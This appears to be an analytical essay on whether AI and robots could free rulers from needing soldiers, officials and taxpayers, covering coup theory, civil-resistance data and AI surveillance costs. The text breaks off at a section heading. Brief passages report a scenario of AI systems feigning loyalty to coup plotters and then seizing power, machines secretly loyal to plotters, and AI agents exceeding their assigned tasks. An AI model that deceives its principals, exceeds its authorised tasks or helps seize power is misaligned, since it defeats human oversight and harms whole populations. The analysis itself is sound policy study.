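# AI and the concentration of power: how rulers could come to control a population without needing its cooperation

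## What rulers need from other people

A ruler is the person or small group, elected or not, that gives a state's final orders. Rulers need soldiers and police to enforce those orders, officials to turn them into permits, court files and tax bills, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for all of this. Any of these people can refuse, and political writers have argued for nearly five centuries that the possibility of refusal limits what a ruler can do. Researchers and people inside AI companies have recently begun to worry that if AI systems and robots did enough of the work, refusal would stop mattering, and a few people could control a whole population whether it cooperated or not.

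### Why the many obey

Around 1550, the French student Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people put up with one tyrant who is no stronger than any of them. His *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which Harry Kurz translated into English in 1942, points out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he relies on his subjects to spy on and beat one another. La Boétie concluded that the tyrant would fall, like a giant statue that has lost its pedestal, if his subjects simply stopped serving him, and that they would not need to attack him.

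La Boétie's own account of tyranny shows why it is hard for people to bring down a tyrant by refusing to serve. People who grow up under a tyrant think their condition is natural, and many of them profit from it. La Boétie described a chain: five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, six thousand govern provinces or handle money under the six hundred, and hundreds of thousands, even millions, below them get smaller favours. Someone in the middle of this chain who stops serving alone loses his post, and perhaps his head, and the tyranny continues without him. Refusal works when many people refuse at once, but each of them has to guess what the others will do.

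Nearly two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the claim its best-known form in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He wrote that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have nothing to support them but opinion. By opinion he meant people's beliefs that their government serves the general interest, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to what they own. He considered fear secondary because a tyrant acting alone can use force against only a few people. Subjects who fear a tyrant really fear the other people they expect to obey him.

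Hume extended the claim to the harshest despotisms. A sultan of Egypt could drive his harmless subjects like cattle, but he still had to win over his soldiers, the Mamluks. Hume thought a government is secure when the general public believes in its usefulness, or when "those who have the force in their hands" do. So a ruler always needs some people but may need very few of the people he rules, which matters a great deal for the argument about AI. How far down the hierarchy this need extends is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between soldiers, officials and farm workers.

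### Force, administration and revenue

Rulers need other people to use force, run the administration and produce revenue. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar used much the same division in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They wrote that even dictators rely on personnel for military force, civil servants for government action and a broad workforce for economic output.

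A ruler can escape one of these needs and still have another. In another essay, Hume observed that two seemingly absolute rulers faced different limits. The sultan was master of any individual's life and fortune but could not impose a new tax, while the king of France could tax as he pleased but ran a risk if he went after individuals. Similarly, a machine army would remove only part of a ruler's dependence on other people. A ruler with robot soldiers but no other source of income would still live on what his subjects produce, so he would need them alive and working.

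The people who meet each need also refuse in different ways. Soldiers can decline to fire or can change sides, which political scientists call defection. Officials rarely need to defy an order openly, since they can delay it, soften it or lose the file. Workers strike, farmers hide grain, and firms move money abroad.

### Being needed and being dangerous

People have leverage, or influence, over a ruler when the ruler would lose something if they stopped working or if they attacked. Palace guards have both kinds of leverage. La Boétie claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than escaped danger with their help. Tax accountants have leverage only because the ruler needs their work, while a crowd of unemployed young men has it only because they could attack.

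AI would affect the two sources of leverage differently. Substitution, the replacement of people by AI systems or robots in work that rulers need done, removes the leverage people have from being needed but not, by itself, the leverage they have from being dangerous. People whose labour has lost its value can still hold mass protests or burn down a ministry, and they may have more reason to. To remove that leverage too, a ruler needs guards who will not hesitate to use force and early knowledge of who is organising. Machines might also do the guarding and surveillance, but that claim needs separate evidence.

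In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished power, which comes from people acting together and always needs numbers, from violence, which relies on implements and can up to a point do without numbers. She argued that a government outguns its people only as long as its soldiers obey. In the Hungarian Revolution, the weapons changed hands within hours. She concluded that no government had ever rested on violence alone, and that only robot soldiers could change that, by letting one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. She did not ask who would build, fuel and pay for the robots, so her argument covers rulers' need for people to supply force, but not their need for people to provide administration and revenue.

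### Rule by a few people, or by the machines themselves

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people must agree before a decision binds everyone. This can happen in an autocracy, a state whose people cannot remove the ruler in free elections and whose courts are not independent enough to check him. If such a ruler once needed six thousand henchmen and now needs sixty, power has become more concentrated, even though the constitution has not changed. It can also happen in an open society, where people can criticise, organise against and replace their rulers without punishment. In an open society, the number of people who must agree can fall further, and more people stand to lose when it does.

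Power is already very unequal. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar wrote that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, though she added that power is still substantially distributed. Elections constrain the rulers of those countries weakly or not at all, so the rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers is one of the few checks left. Losing that check would therefore matter even in countries that are not democracies.

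In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar described the danger as AI enabling a small group of humans to gain huge, unchecked power over everyone else. Much writing on AI concerns a different fear, that AI systems would take power for themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats the two separately in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He uses "misuse for seizing power" for cases where AI systems follow orders and the people giving the orders are the problem, and "autonomy risks" for cases where the systems pursue aims that nobody gave them.

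A coup that people carry out with AI can turn into an AI takeover. Forethought describes a scenario in which plotters stage a successful coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims, and the systems later seize power from them.

### The argument in five premises

The case that AI could free rulers from the people they rule comes down to five claims:

1. Rulers have depended on many other people for force, administration and revenue.
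2. This dependence gave those people leverage over their rulers.
3. AI systems and robots can do the work that those people did.
4. The AI will obey the ruler.
5. Nothing else will replace the lost limit.

If all five are true, a few people could control a population against its will. That doesn't mean they would want to, and a population that depends on its rulers' goodwill might live quite well for a time.

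Each premise can have some exceptions. A ruler who needs two hundred engineers still depends on other people, but two hundred people are far easier to pay, watch and frighten than two hundred thousand. However, the premises must all hold for the same ruler at the same time. If taxpayers and workers can bring down a government just by refusing to cooperate, then a government that replaces its army still depends on them, unless it has some other income, as oil states do.

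Dean Ball, of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, gave his own views in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an August 2026 post on the company's blog. He describes the modern state as the result of a long bargain. Political power depended on the support of soldiers, police and a vast bureaucracy, and on taxes from people who had to be willing to pay. Ball writes that autonomous systems may soon let states use force without cooperative soldiers. Data centres could supply the revenue, and machines could do much of the bureaucracy's work. The public would then have little or no bargaining power, and Ball thinks this could happen while people go on voting as usual.

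Ball quotes Hume as saying that rulers have nothing to support them but "[popular] opinion", but "popular" is Ball's addition. It excludes the opinion of soldiers such as the Mamluks, and so makes the public's leverage look more secure than Hume's essay allows. Many subjects in history paid their taxes because armed men stood behind the collector, and their willingness hardly mattered. How much the public ever gained from its rulers by being needed has to be shown for each group separately.

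Ball also mentions an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He writes that AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators had not anticipated or authorised. He raises this as a separate danger, but it is also a reason to doubt that a ruler's machines would reliably obey.

Amodei's version has more to do with cruelty than with bargaining. Autocracies today need humans to carry out their orders, he argues, and humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. An autocracy that ran on AI would have no such limits. He is thinking of systems that surpass Nobel laureates in most fields and run in millions of copies, though he grants that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he expects. Besides replacing people, some of his examples would make the population less dangerous to rulers, such as drones that follow every citizen and AI that reads a country's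 communications and finds pockets of disloyalty before they grow. He also worries that democracies' safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on the public could fail because so few people would be needed to operate the tools.

Amodei also argues for the fifth premise, that nothing would replace the lost limit. He says defensive drones and better cyberdefence will work only for someone who has comparably powerful AI. A balance between rival states would not help their subjects either, since each state could still repress its own population. He believes the right policies could prevent all this.

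The whole argument rests on the history, but each man covers it in a few sentences and gives no examples. This is a more serious weakness than their working for companies that sell the technology, which is no reason to dismiss what they say. Amodei admits to some awkwardness when he lists AI companies among the actors he fears.

Forethought's April 2025 report treats obedience more carefully. It examines singular loyalty, in which AI systems obey one person or office and no law or institution above it. The report does not expect this by default, because it foresees pressure to build systems that follow the law, especially in the army and government, but it warns that a determined head of state could override that pressure. A new ruler with singularly loyal systems could do without even the supporters who helped in the coup, and so would need neither La Boétie's inner six nor the six thousand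 below them. The report assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers, capabilities it describes as far beyond those of systems at the time.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says that people who tried to grab power in the past needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that enough refusals could stop them. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such attempts, even when the request comes from Anthropic. The document states what the company wants but does not show that training produces a model that refuses. A ruler with a choice of suppliers would also presumably buy a model that complies.

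Critics can raise three main doubts about the rest of the argument. Machines may be unable to do enough of the work to matter. Rulers who use them may also come to depend on the people who make chips, supply electricity and keep the systems running; Amodei himself calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. AI also strengthens citizens, who could use it to organise and to watch their rulers, unless the rulers keep the best systems to themselves.

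## Soldiers and police, and the machines that could replace them

A ruler turns to soldiers and police when other people have stopped obeying him. If a crowd fills the capital and the troops won't clear it, he may have only days left in power. The history of uprisings and coups largely confirms that soldiers and police limit rulers by refusing orders. But rulers have also survived many refusals by finding someone else to carry out the order.

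### Defection and the success of uprisings

The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth that they later expanded into a book. The article covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. By this standard, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

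Stephan and Chenoweth also recorded whether the ruler's security forces had defected, which they counted only when the forces failed to carry out orders on a large scale. Security forces defected in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. They reported that defection made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed, but found no significant effect for violent campaigns.

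The figure of forty-six is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a campaign without defections has a one-in-three chance of success, or odds of 1 to 2. Multiplying those odds by forty-six gives 23 to 1, or a chance of about 96%. In this example, defections roughly triple the chance of success, a large effect but much smaller than "forty-six times more likely" suggests. The estimate also comes from only 94 campaigns and probably depends on a handful in which soldiers defected and the uprising still failed, so reclassifying a few of them could change it a lot. Among the 234 campaigns of both kinds that rulers met with violence, defections multiplied the odds of success by only about four and a half.

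It is also unclear whether the defections or the campaign's success came first, because the data record only whether forces defected at any time up to the end of a campaign. Soldiers who see that a ruler is losing have good reason to leave him, so some defections may be a result of the campaign's success. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that their design could not establish causality.

Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large defections by the security forces. Stephan and Chenoweth suggested that civilians or officials may switch sides when soldiers do not, as happened in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. Pressure can also come from abroad. In November 1991 Indonesian troops in occupied East Timor fired on a peaceful funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. The soldiers obeyed, but a British filmmaker recorded the massacre, and the next year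 the US Congress voted to cut military training aid to Indonesia. After President Suharto fell, his successor agreed to a 1999 referendum under strong foreign pressure, and almost 80% of voters chose independence. Replacing the soldiers with perfectly obedient machines would not have protected Indonesia from that pressure.

Other researchers have criticised the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. Lehoucq (2015), in *Does Nonviolence Work?*, argued that against authoritarian regimes, civil disobedience fails as often as violence. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's main models and found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign could, on average, overturn the result. He suspects that the data omit many such failures, because peaceful protests that fail early attract little international attention. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in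 *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, wrote that the book reported some results wrongly, in ways that favoured its conclusion.

The website for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) now has an erratum and corrected tables from April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page also lists an August 2026 working paper by Chenoweth and Stephan, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

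The argument about AI depends more on whether defection helps uprisings succeed than on whether peaceful campaigns beat violent ones. If loyal police immediately crushed most of the campaigns missing from the data, those campaigns failed without defections, and adding them would make defection look more important.

Uprisings have become less successful since the period these data cover. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline partly to savvier responses by states and partly to changes in the movements themselves. According to Peace Magazine, Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab says that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010. The two figures cover different sets of movements, so they don't necessarily conflict. One possible reason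 for the decline, according to Peace Science Digest, is that governments have become better at keeping their security forces from defecting. Rulers have done this while still relying on human forces, before robots could do much of the work of soldiers and police.

*A long walk to freedom?* (Williamson, 2018), a master's thesis on 250 violent and nonviolent insurrections between 1945 and 2006, found that security forces became less likely to defect the longer a nonviolent campaign went on. A ruler whose forces stay loyal for the first few months may therefore be past the greatest risk of defection.

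### Why officers change sides together

Soldiers have the same problem as the people in La Boétie's chain. An officer who refuses orders alone may be shot, but one who refuses along with the whole army may end up in the new government. The political scientist Naunihal Singh based a theory of coups on this. For his book *Seizing Power*, he collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants for about 300 hours.

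Singh argued that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority quotes him. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side, so they join whichever side they expect the others to join. An unpopular faction can therefore win if everyone believes it has already won. Singh rejected two common views of coups, that they are battles won by the stronger side and that they are elections among officers won by the more popular side.

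One of Singh's main cases is Moscow in August 1991, when hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, resisted them from the parliament building. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) summarises Singh's account. The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but his side spread the claim, much of it false, that officers and soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The coup failed because the plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and cancelled the assault on the parliament at the last moment.

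Orbach, a historian of military revolts, accepts Singh's general theory but thinks he underrates the influence of beliefs and civilians. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth were in Ghana, and his data start in 1950. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived. In Tokyo in 1936, army rebels lost once the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered their suppression. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters occupied a major television station, but the president reached the public through an aide's iPhone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Officers may well follow the side they expect to win, but ideology and crowds help to form that expectation.

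The theory also helps explain the link between defection and successful uprisings. A ruler who looks weak loses soldiers, and losing soldiers makes him look weaker, so defection can be both a cause and a result of his fall.

A coordinated minority can also defeat a much larger force that does nothing. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, argued in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI, that if a tenth of the military backs a coup and convinces the rest that resistance is hopeless, the coup can succeed even though most soldiers dislike it. He applied the same reasoning to an automated army. If 10% of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotters, they would be enough if the other 90% did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis. Machines that merely decline to take part in a coup would therefore be a weaker safeguard than they sound.

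### The ruler's dilemma with his guards

An army strong enough to protect a ruler from his people is usually strong enough to remove him. The Mamluks in Hume's example protected the sultan, but he had to keep their goodwill because they could also overthrow him. Between 1950 and 2000, 80% of the countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% of those in Latin America had at least one coup attempt, according to the legal site Lawfare's review of Singh's book.

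Rulers have tried to escape this dilemma by dividing their forces. They set up a presidential guard to watch the army and a secret police to watch the guard. They give the best units to brothers and cousins, or to officers from a minority that would suffer if the ruler fell. These measures make it harder for officers to plot together, but also harder for them to cooperate in a war. A ruler who promotes people for loyalty also ends up with less competent generals.

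Machines that obeyed the ruler could ease this trade-off by giving him strong forces without strong generals. Even a small machine guard that couldn't defeat the whole army might help, since on Singh's theory it would only have to make officers doubt that a coup could work.

Machines under central control would create a new danger for the ruler. Today, a general planning a coup has to persuade other officers to join, and any of them may inform on him. Someone who gained control of a machine army's command system would have fewer people to persuade. So a ruler who no longer needs thousands of guards may depend more on the few people with access to that system.

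### Six confrontations

Comparing rulers who fell with rulers who survived gives some idea of when refusal matters. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, where several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready. Many marchers feared a massacre. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, no clear order to attack came from Berlin, and the local commanders held their men back. This was more an unwillingness to start killing without firm orders than a mutiny. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, so the East German leaders had no outside force to send instead. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

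The refusal in Moscow in 1991 was more open. The coup plotters wanted Alpha, a special unit of the KGB, to help storm the parliament, but its officers refused. Other commanders were already reluctant to commit themselves, so the plotters had nobody they trusted to carry out the assault.

In Tunisia the police fired on protesters for weeks before President Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011. He had kept the army small and excluded its officers from his patronage, so they had little to lose if he fell. The army did not rescue him when his police could no longer control the streets. In the popular story, its chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, refused an order to shoot, though later accounts dispute that he received one.

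In 1989, the Chinese leadership overcame a general's refusal to act against protesters in Beijing. The general, Xu Qinxian, commanded the 38th Group Army. When he refused in May to lead his troops against the protesters, his superiors removed him, and he later went to prison. Crowds blocked the first columns that entered the city, and residents fed some of the stranded soldiers and argued with them. The leaders pulled these troops back, assembled a larger force from several parts of the country and sent it in on the night of 3 June. This force killed at least several hundred people. It included Xu's own army, under other officers.

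Refusal was far more widespread in Syria, but President Bashar al-Assad survived it for more than a decade. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted after the uprising began in 2011, and some took up arms against him. Most deserters were Sunni Muslims, while Assad's best-equipped units served under his relatives and other members of his Alawite minority, who feared what would follow his defeat. Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and later Russia made up for some of the losses. Assad fell in December 2024, when much of his army stopped fighting during a rebel offensive that lasted less than two weeks. The collapse fits Singh's theory well, since soldiers who no longer expected their side to win had little reason to keep fighting.

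In Belarus, hardly any police or soldiers defected. After the disputed presidential election of August 2020, hundreds of thousands of people protested, and riot police beat and detained thousands. Some officers resigned and threw their uniforms away on camera, but no unit changed sides. Vladimir Putin also announced that Russia had prepared a police force to help President Alexander Lukashenko if necessary.

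The rulers who survived had other forces to send and enough time to send them. The number of people who refused does not explain the difference, since far more soldiers deserted Assad in 2011 than refused orders in Moscow in 1991. The replacement forces also had reasons to obey that the first soldiers lacked. They came from another region, belonged to a threatened minority or expected punishment if the ruler lost. Stephan and Chenoweth similarly note that social, religious and linguistic distance from the security forces may reduce a movement's leverage.

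These six cases cannot properly test the pattern because they are famous and their endings are known, but they suggest a way to think about armed machines. Rulers have long replaced local men who would not shoot with foreign mercenaries or troops from distant provinces. The Chinese leaders needed about two weeks to assemble their second force. A ruler with machines in a depot might need only hours, and residents could not win the machines over by bringing them food.

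### How many machines would be enough

A ruler would not have to replace all of his soldiers. Suppose an order to clear a city needs the cooperation of 60 out of 100 units, and each unit independently has a 50% chance of complying. On average 50 units comply, and the chance that at least 60 do is only about 3%.

If machines that always comply fill 30 of the 100 posts, the ruler needs only 30 of the remaining 70 units to comply. He can expect about 35 to do this, and the order succeeds about 90% of the time. Replacing fewer than a third of the soldiers has turned an order that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds, even though the remaining soldiers are just as reluctant as before.

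The result depends heavily on the assumption that units decide independently. If 100 units do, the number that comply nearly always falls between 40 and 60, so a modest change in the number the ruler needs can greatly change the ruler's chance of getting enough. Real soldiers watch each other, so suppose instead that all units are more willing to comply on some days than on others. Each complies with probability 0.7 on a good day for the ruler and 0.3 on a bad day, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. The average is still 0.5, but about 70 units comply on a good day and about 30 on a bad one.

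| Posts filled by machines | Human units that must comply | Chance of success if units decide independently | Chance of success if units share a mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 of 100 | 3% | 49% |
| 10 | 50 of 90 | 17% | 50% |
| 20 | 40 of 80 | 54% | 50% |
| 30 | 30 of 70 | about 90% | 51% |
| 40 | 20 of 60 | over 99% | 67% |
| 50 | 10 of 50 | over 99% | 98% |
| 60 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 100% |

When units tend to obey or refuse together, the ruler has about an even chance without machines. The first 30 machines hardly help him, because on a good day he doesn't need them and on a bad day they aren't enough. Only about 21 of his 70 human units comply on a bad day, which gives him 51 of the 60 units he needs. To count on winning even then, he has to fill about 50 posts with machines. Partial substitution is still enough, but he needs considerably more of it than in the first calculation.

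However, machines could change the soldiers' mood, which this version assumes is fixed. If officers follow the side they expect to win, 30 machine units that everyone knows will obey give each officer a reason to obey too. An officer who once had to consider whether 60 fellow commanders would go along now has to consider only 30. Machines would then add their own force and also make human refusal less likely. But seeing robots fire on their neighbours could also disgust soldiers so much that they turned against the ruler, and no historical case shows which reaction would be more common.

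The example also assumes that a machine can fill any post. Suppose the ruler has his 30 machines and units decide independently, but five human posts are indispensable, perhaps because those units arm the machines or run their communications. The chance that all five comply is one-half to the fifth power, or about 3%, so the order's chance of success falls back to roughly where it started.

But the ruler can now spend on five units what he once spent on the loyalty of 100, so he can pay each one twenty times as much. If that raises each unit's probability of complying to 0.95, the order succeeds about three-quarters of the time. Indispensable people therefore seriously limit a ruler only if he cannot make them reliable.

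### What armed machines can do

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The bomb-carrying robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016 was not autonomous under the department's definition, because an officer steered it.

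Most of the public evidence on more independent machines comes from wars. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating fighters. The panel described the Kargu-2 as able to attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that one had killed anybody while acting on its own. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves for the last part of a flight once an operator has chosen the target, so jamming the radio no longer stops them. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with ground robots and drones and no infantry, though people controlled the machines remotely. These examples are from 2024 or earlier, and drones have developed quickly, so they understate what a ruler could obtain in late 2026.

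Attacking soldiers in a trench is a different task from controlling a city. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* predicts that autonomous vehicles will be "cheap, effective, and loyal weapons against protestors" and points to China's investment in police robots. It describes no test of such a machine against a crowd, so it gives reason to worry about where the technology is going but is weaker evidence of what a ruler can already do.

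The difficulty of replacing soldiers and police with machines also depends on what the ruler wants. An army that follows the laws of war needs weapons that can distinguish fighters from bystanders, which are hard to build. A ruler willing to kill bystanders doesn't need that ability, so he may be able to use weapons with technical shortcomings that would keep a lawful army from using them.

Killing people indiscriminately can also "backfire" on a ruler, the word Stephan and Chenoweth use for repression that breaks obedience among his supporters, brings more people into the streets and provokes condemnation abroad. Machines would not defect in disgust, but citizens and foreign governments could react just as they do now. It is uncertain how much this protects a crowd, since Stephan and Chenoweth found that a regime's violence had no statistically significant effect on the outcome of nonviolent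 campaigns.

Most police work also requires more than the ability to kill. To arrest an organiser, someone has to find her in a building, restrain her without killing her, take her away and guard her for months. Troops holding a district have to search houses, staff checkpoints and decide whom to let through. A small battery-powered drone usually flies for less than an hour, and then someone must replace the battery, repair any damage and bring more ammunition. Robots may learn to do these jobs, but it is hard to predict how soon from the evidence on aerial attack. For now, machines look most useful to a ruler for frightening or killing people in the open, while human police make the arrests.

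Remote-controlled machines already give a ruler some of what he would gain from autonomous ones. He can choose operators for their loyalty and station them far from the crowd. They can still delay or refuse orders, but protesters cannot talk to them face to face. If one operator can direct several machines, the ruler also needs fewer willing people, even if a human approves every shot.

### Would technicians be the new guards?

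A ruler whose machines need arming, charging and repairing still depends on the people who do that work. There would be fewer of these workers than there are soldiers, so he could secure their loyalty more easily, as with the five units in the example.

However, a small number of technicians could have more leverage than the same number of soldiers. A single engineer might stop hundreds of machines by disabling their control system. Technicians can also pass off sabotage as a fault, and they may be harder to replace. In 1989 China's leaders could bring in soldiers from other regions, but a ruler whose specialists refuse to work cannot train new ones in two weeks. If the machines need foreign parts or software updates, he also depends on suppliers whom his police cannot threaten.

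But technicians would probably refuse less often, and often too late. Soldiers in front of a crowd can see whom they are about to shoot, and may recognise a neighbour. Someone replacing batteries in a depot doesn't see the crowd and can tell himself that he is only maintaining equipment. A technician's refusal also works more slowly than a soldier's, which takes effect at once, because the machines keep working until they run down or break. A ruler who needs three days to clear a capital can use machines that technicians armed and serviced the week before. To stop him in time, the technicians would have to disable the machines deliberately, which is more dangerous than failing to turn up for work and much easier to punish as treason.

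The longer a ruler's machines can run without technicians, the less technicians could replace soldiers as a limit on his power. If the machines need skilled attention every few hours, a walkout by technicians could end a crackdown. If the machines can run for a month without them, the ruler has time to crush the uprising first and deal with the technicians afterwards.

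## Surveillance and propaganda

A ruler who arrests the organisers of a protest before it starts does not have to order soldiers to fire on it. Surveillance can make him less dependent on soldiers even if he has no armed robots. It also weakens people whose work he no longer needs but who could still threaten him, because a crowd usually forms only when somebody organises it. But until recently, watching a whole population closely took enormous human labour.

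### The people who did the watching

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to BStU, the German agency that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) credits the informant count to the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who raised an earlier estimate of 174,000. Page (2026) points out in *AI and democracy* that there was roughly one employee or informant for every 60 of East Germany's approximately 16 million inhabitants.

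Most informants had ordinary jobs and reported on the side, so the ratio overstates how much time they spent informing. Still, they heard things no microphone would have picked up. They reported anything from a private remark to political activity, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi documents, and occasionally tried to influence people directly.

The East German leaders depended on their informants and secret police much as other rulers depend on soldiers. An informant could exaggerate or keep quiet, and such a large secret police force might turn on them. Surveillance also failed to save the government in October 1989, because it still needed men willing to attack the marchers in Leipzig.

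Secret police also needed people to read what their watchers collected. In *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, Bencherif repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that the Soviet KGB never had enough people to read millions of reports on millions of citizens every day. Much of what a secret police force gathered could therefore go unread.

### What a machine substitute would cost

Page imagines a state that assigns an AI agent to monitor each citizen. A rough estimate of the price could assume that a language model reads 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) a day about each of 16 million people. That is about 37,500 English words per person, probably enough to cover most people's conversations and messages.

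A human reading 250 words a minute would need two and a half hours a day for each person. Covering all 16 million people would take 40 million hours a day, or 5 million readers working eight-hour shifts. That is almost a third of the population, more than any state could employ for this work.

The machines would have to read 800 billion tokens a day. At one dollar per million tokens, this would cost $800,000 a day. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* lists current prices of $4.40 for Chinese models and $25 for American ones. The article does not state the unit, but AI companies normally quote prices per million tokens.

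| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.8 million | $0.29 billion | $18 |
| $4.40 | $3.5 million | $1.3 billion | $80 |
| $25 | $20 million | $7.3 billion | $456 |

The two current prices appear to be for text a model writes, which usually costs several times more than text it reads. If so, a system that mostly reads would cost less than the table shows. A ruler could also have a cheap model read everything and pass only the suspicious parts to a better one. If a $1 model passed 2% of the text to a $25 model, the total would be $1.2 million a day.

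At $4.40, the yearly bill would equal about $14,000 for each of the Stasi's full-time employees. Machines are therefore not obviously cheaper than a secret police force, but they could read everything, which the Stasi could not. The cost also grows with the population, and monitoring 1.4 billion people at the same price would cost around $110 billion a year. The government of a country as large as China would therefore have good reason to be selective.

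These sums leave out most of the surveillance system. Somebody has to install the cameras, intercept the messages, turn speech into text and store it all. Two friends who talk in a kitchen with their phones switched off produce nothing for a model to read. The ruler also needs computer chips or a foreign company willing to rent them to him, and he still needs police to make arrests.

Russia has fallen far short of building such a system, even though its government badly wants one. The Insider reports that in May 2026 only about 7% of the country's 15 million video cameras were connected to AI. Russia's security service, the FSB, also commissioned a program to read the media, pick out activists and forecast protests, but the contractor never managed to build a stable version.

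### Arresting organisers before they act

Political scientists call it preventive repression when a ruler arrests, threatens or restricts opponents before they can organise. Suppose 500 people could organise a march of 70,000. A few officers could prevent the march by visiting the 500 one at a time over several months, whereas breaking it up would take thousands of police willing to use force at the same hour.

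None of these officers has to shoot anybody, and they never face the kind of public moment when, according to Singh's theory, officers change sides together. Preventive repression therefore removes some of the need for force and also an occasion for defection.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, distinguishes radicals, who oppose the regime strongly enough to start a protest, from moderates, who might join one. A dictator can arrest the radicals, or spend money on things like welfare and hospitals so that the moderates stay at home. Arresting the radicals is cheaper if he knows who they are. Usually he doesn't, because people hide their opinions from a government that punishes dissent, so he pays for benefits that reach everybody. Xu concludes that the dictator should switch from benefits to arrests once surveillance makes him likely enough to find the radicals.

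If Xu is right, millions of people who would never organise a protest get better services because the ruler fears that they might join one. Surveillance threatens the freedom of activists, but these people could also lose those services once it shows the ruler whom to arrest.

Xu tested the theory on roughly 2,900 Chinese counties and districts, using the staggered rollout of the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance programme. Its first phase set up population databases, terminals that scan identity cards in places such as hotels and stations, and tools for monitoring the internet. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished this phase by 2005, and the rest finished later.

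Xu compared the change in security spending in the early counties with the change in the rest, a method known as difference-in-differences. This removes any lasting difference between the two groups, but not differences that emerge at the same time as the surveillance. By this method, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 11.6% more in the early counties. A second method, which accounts for each county's spending the year before, gave 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

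The second phase added street cameras, which were operating in 660 pilot counties by 2012. Xu measured arrests using a database of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 more arrests per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13, which he describes as almost a doubling. That is only about 60 extra recorded arrests a year across all the pilot counties, though the database surely misses many. By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and others had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that citizens had learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data.

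The evidence on benefits is mixed. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in the counties that had finished the first phase, and this slowdown was considerably larger than the rise in security spending. Education spending showed no clear change. In the camera counties, grain production fell about 5% behind and cotton about 12%. Xu attributes this to less government support for farmers, but these counties may also have been moving away from farming for reasons that his controls missed.

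Xu also expects surveillance to make dictators less reliant on soldiers and so less exposed to coups, but he did not test this. His results on spending even suggest that the early systems gave the police more work, since a database of names is of little use without officers to follow them up.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

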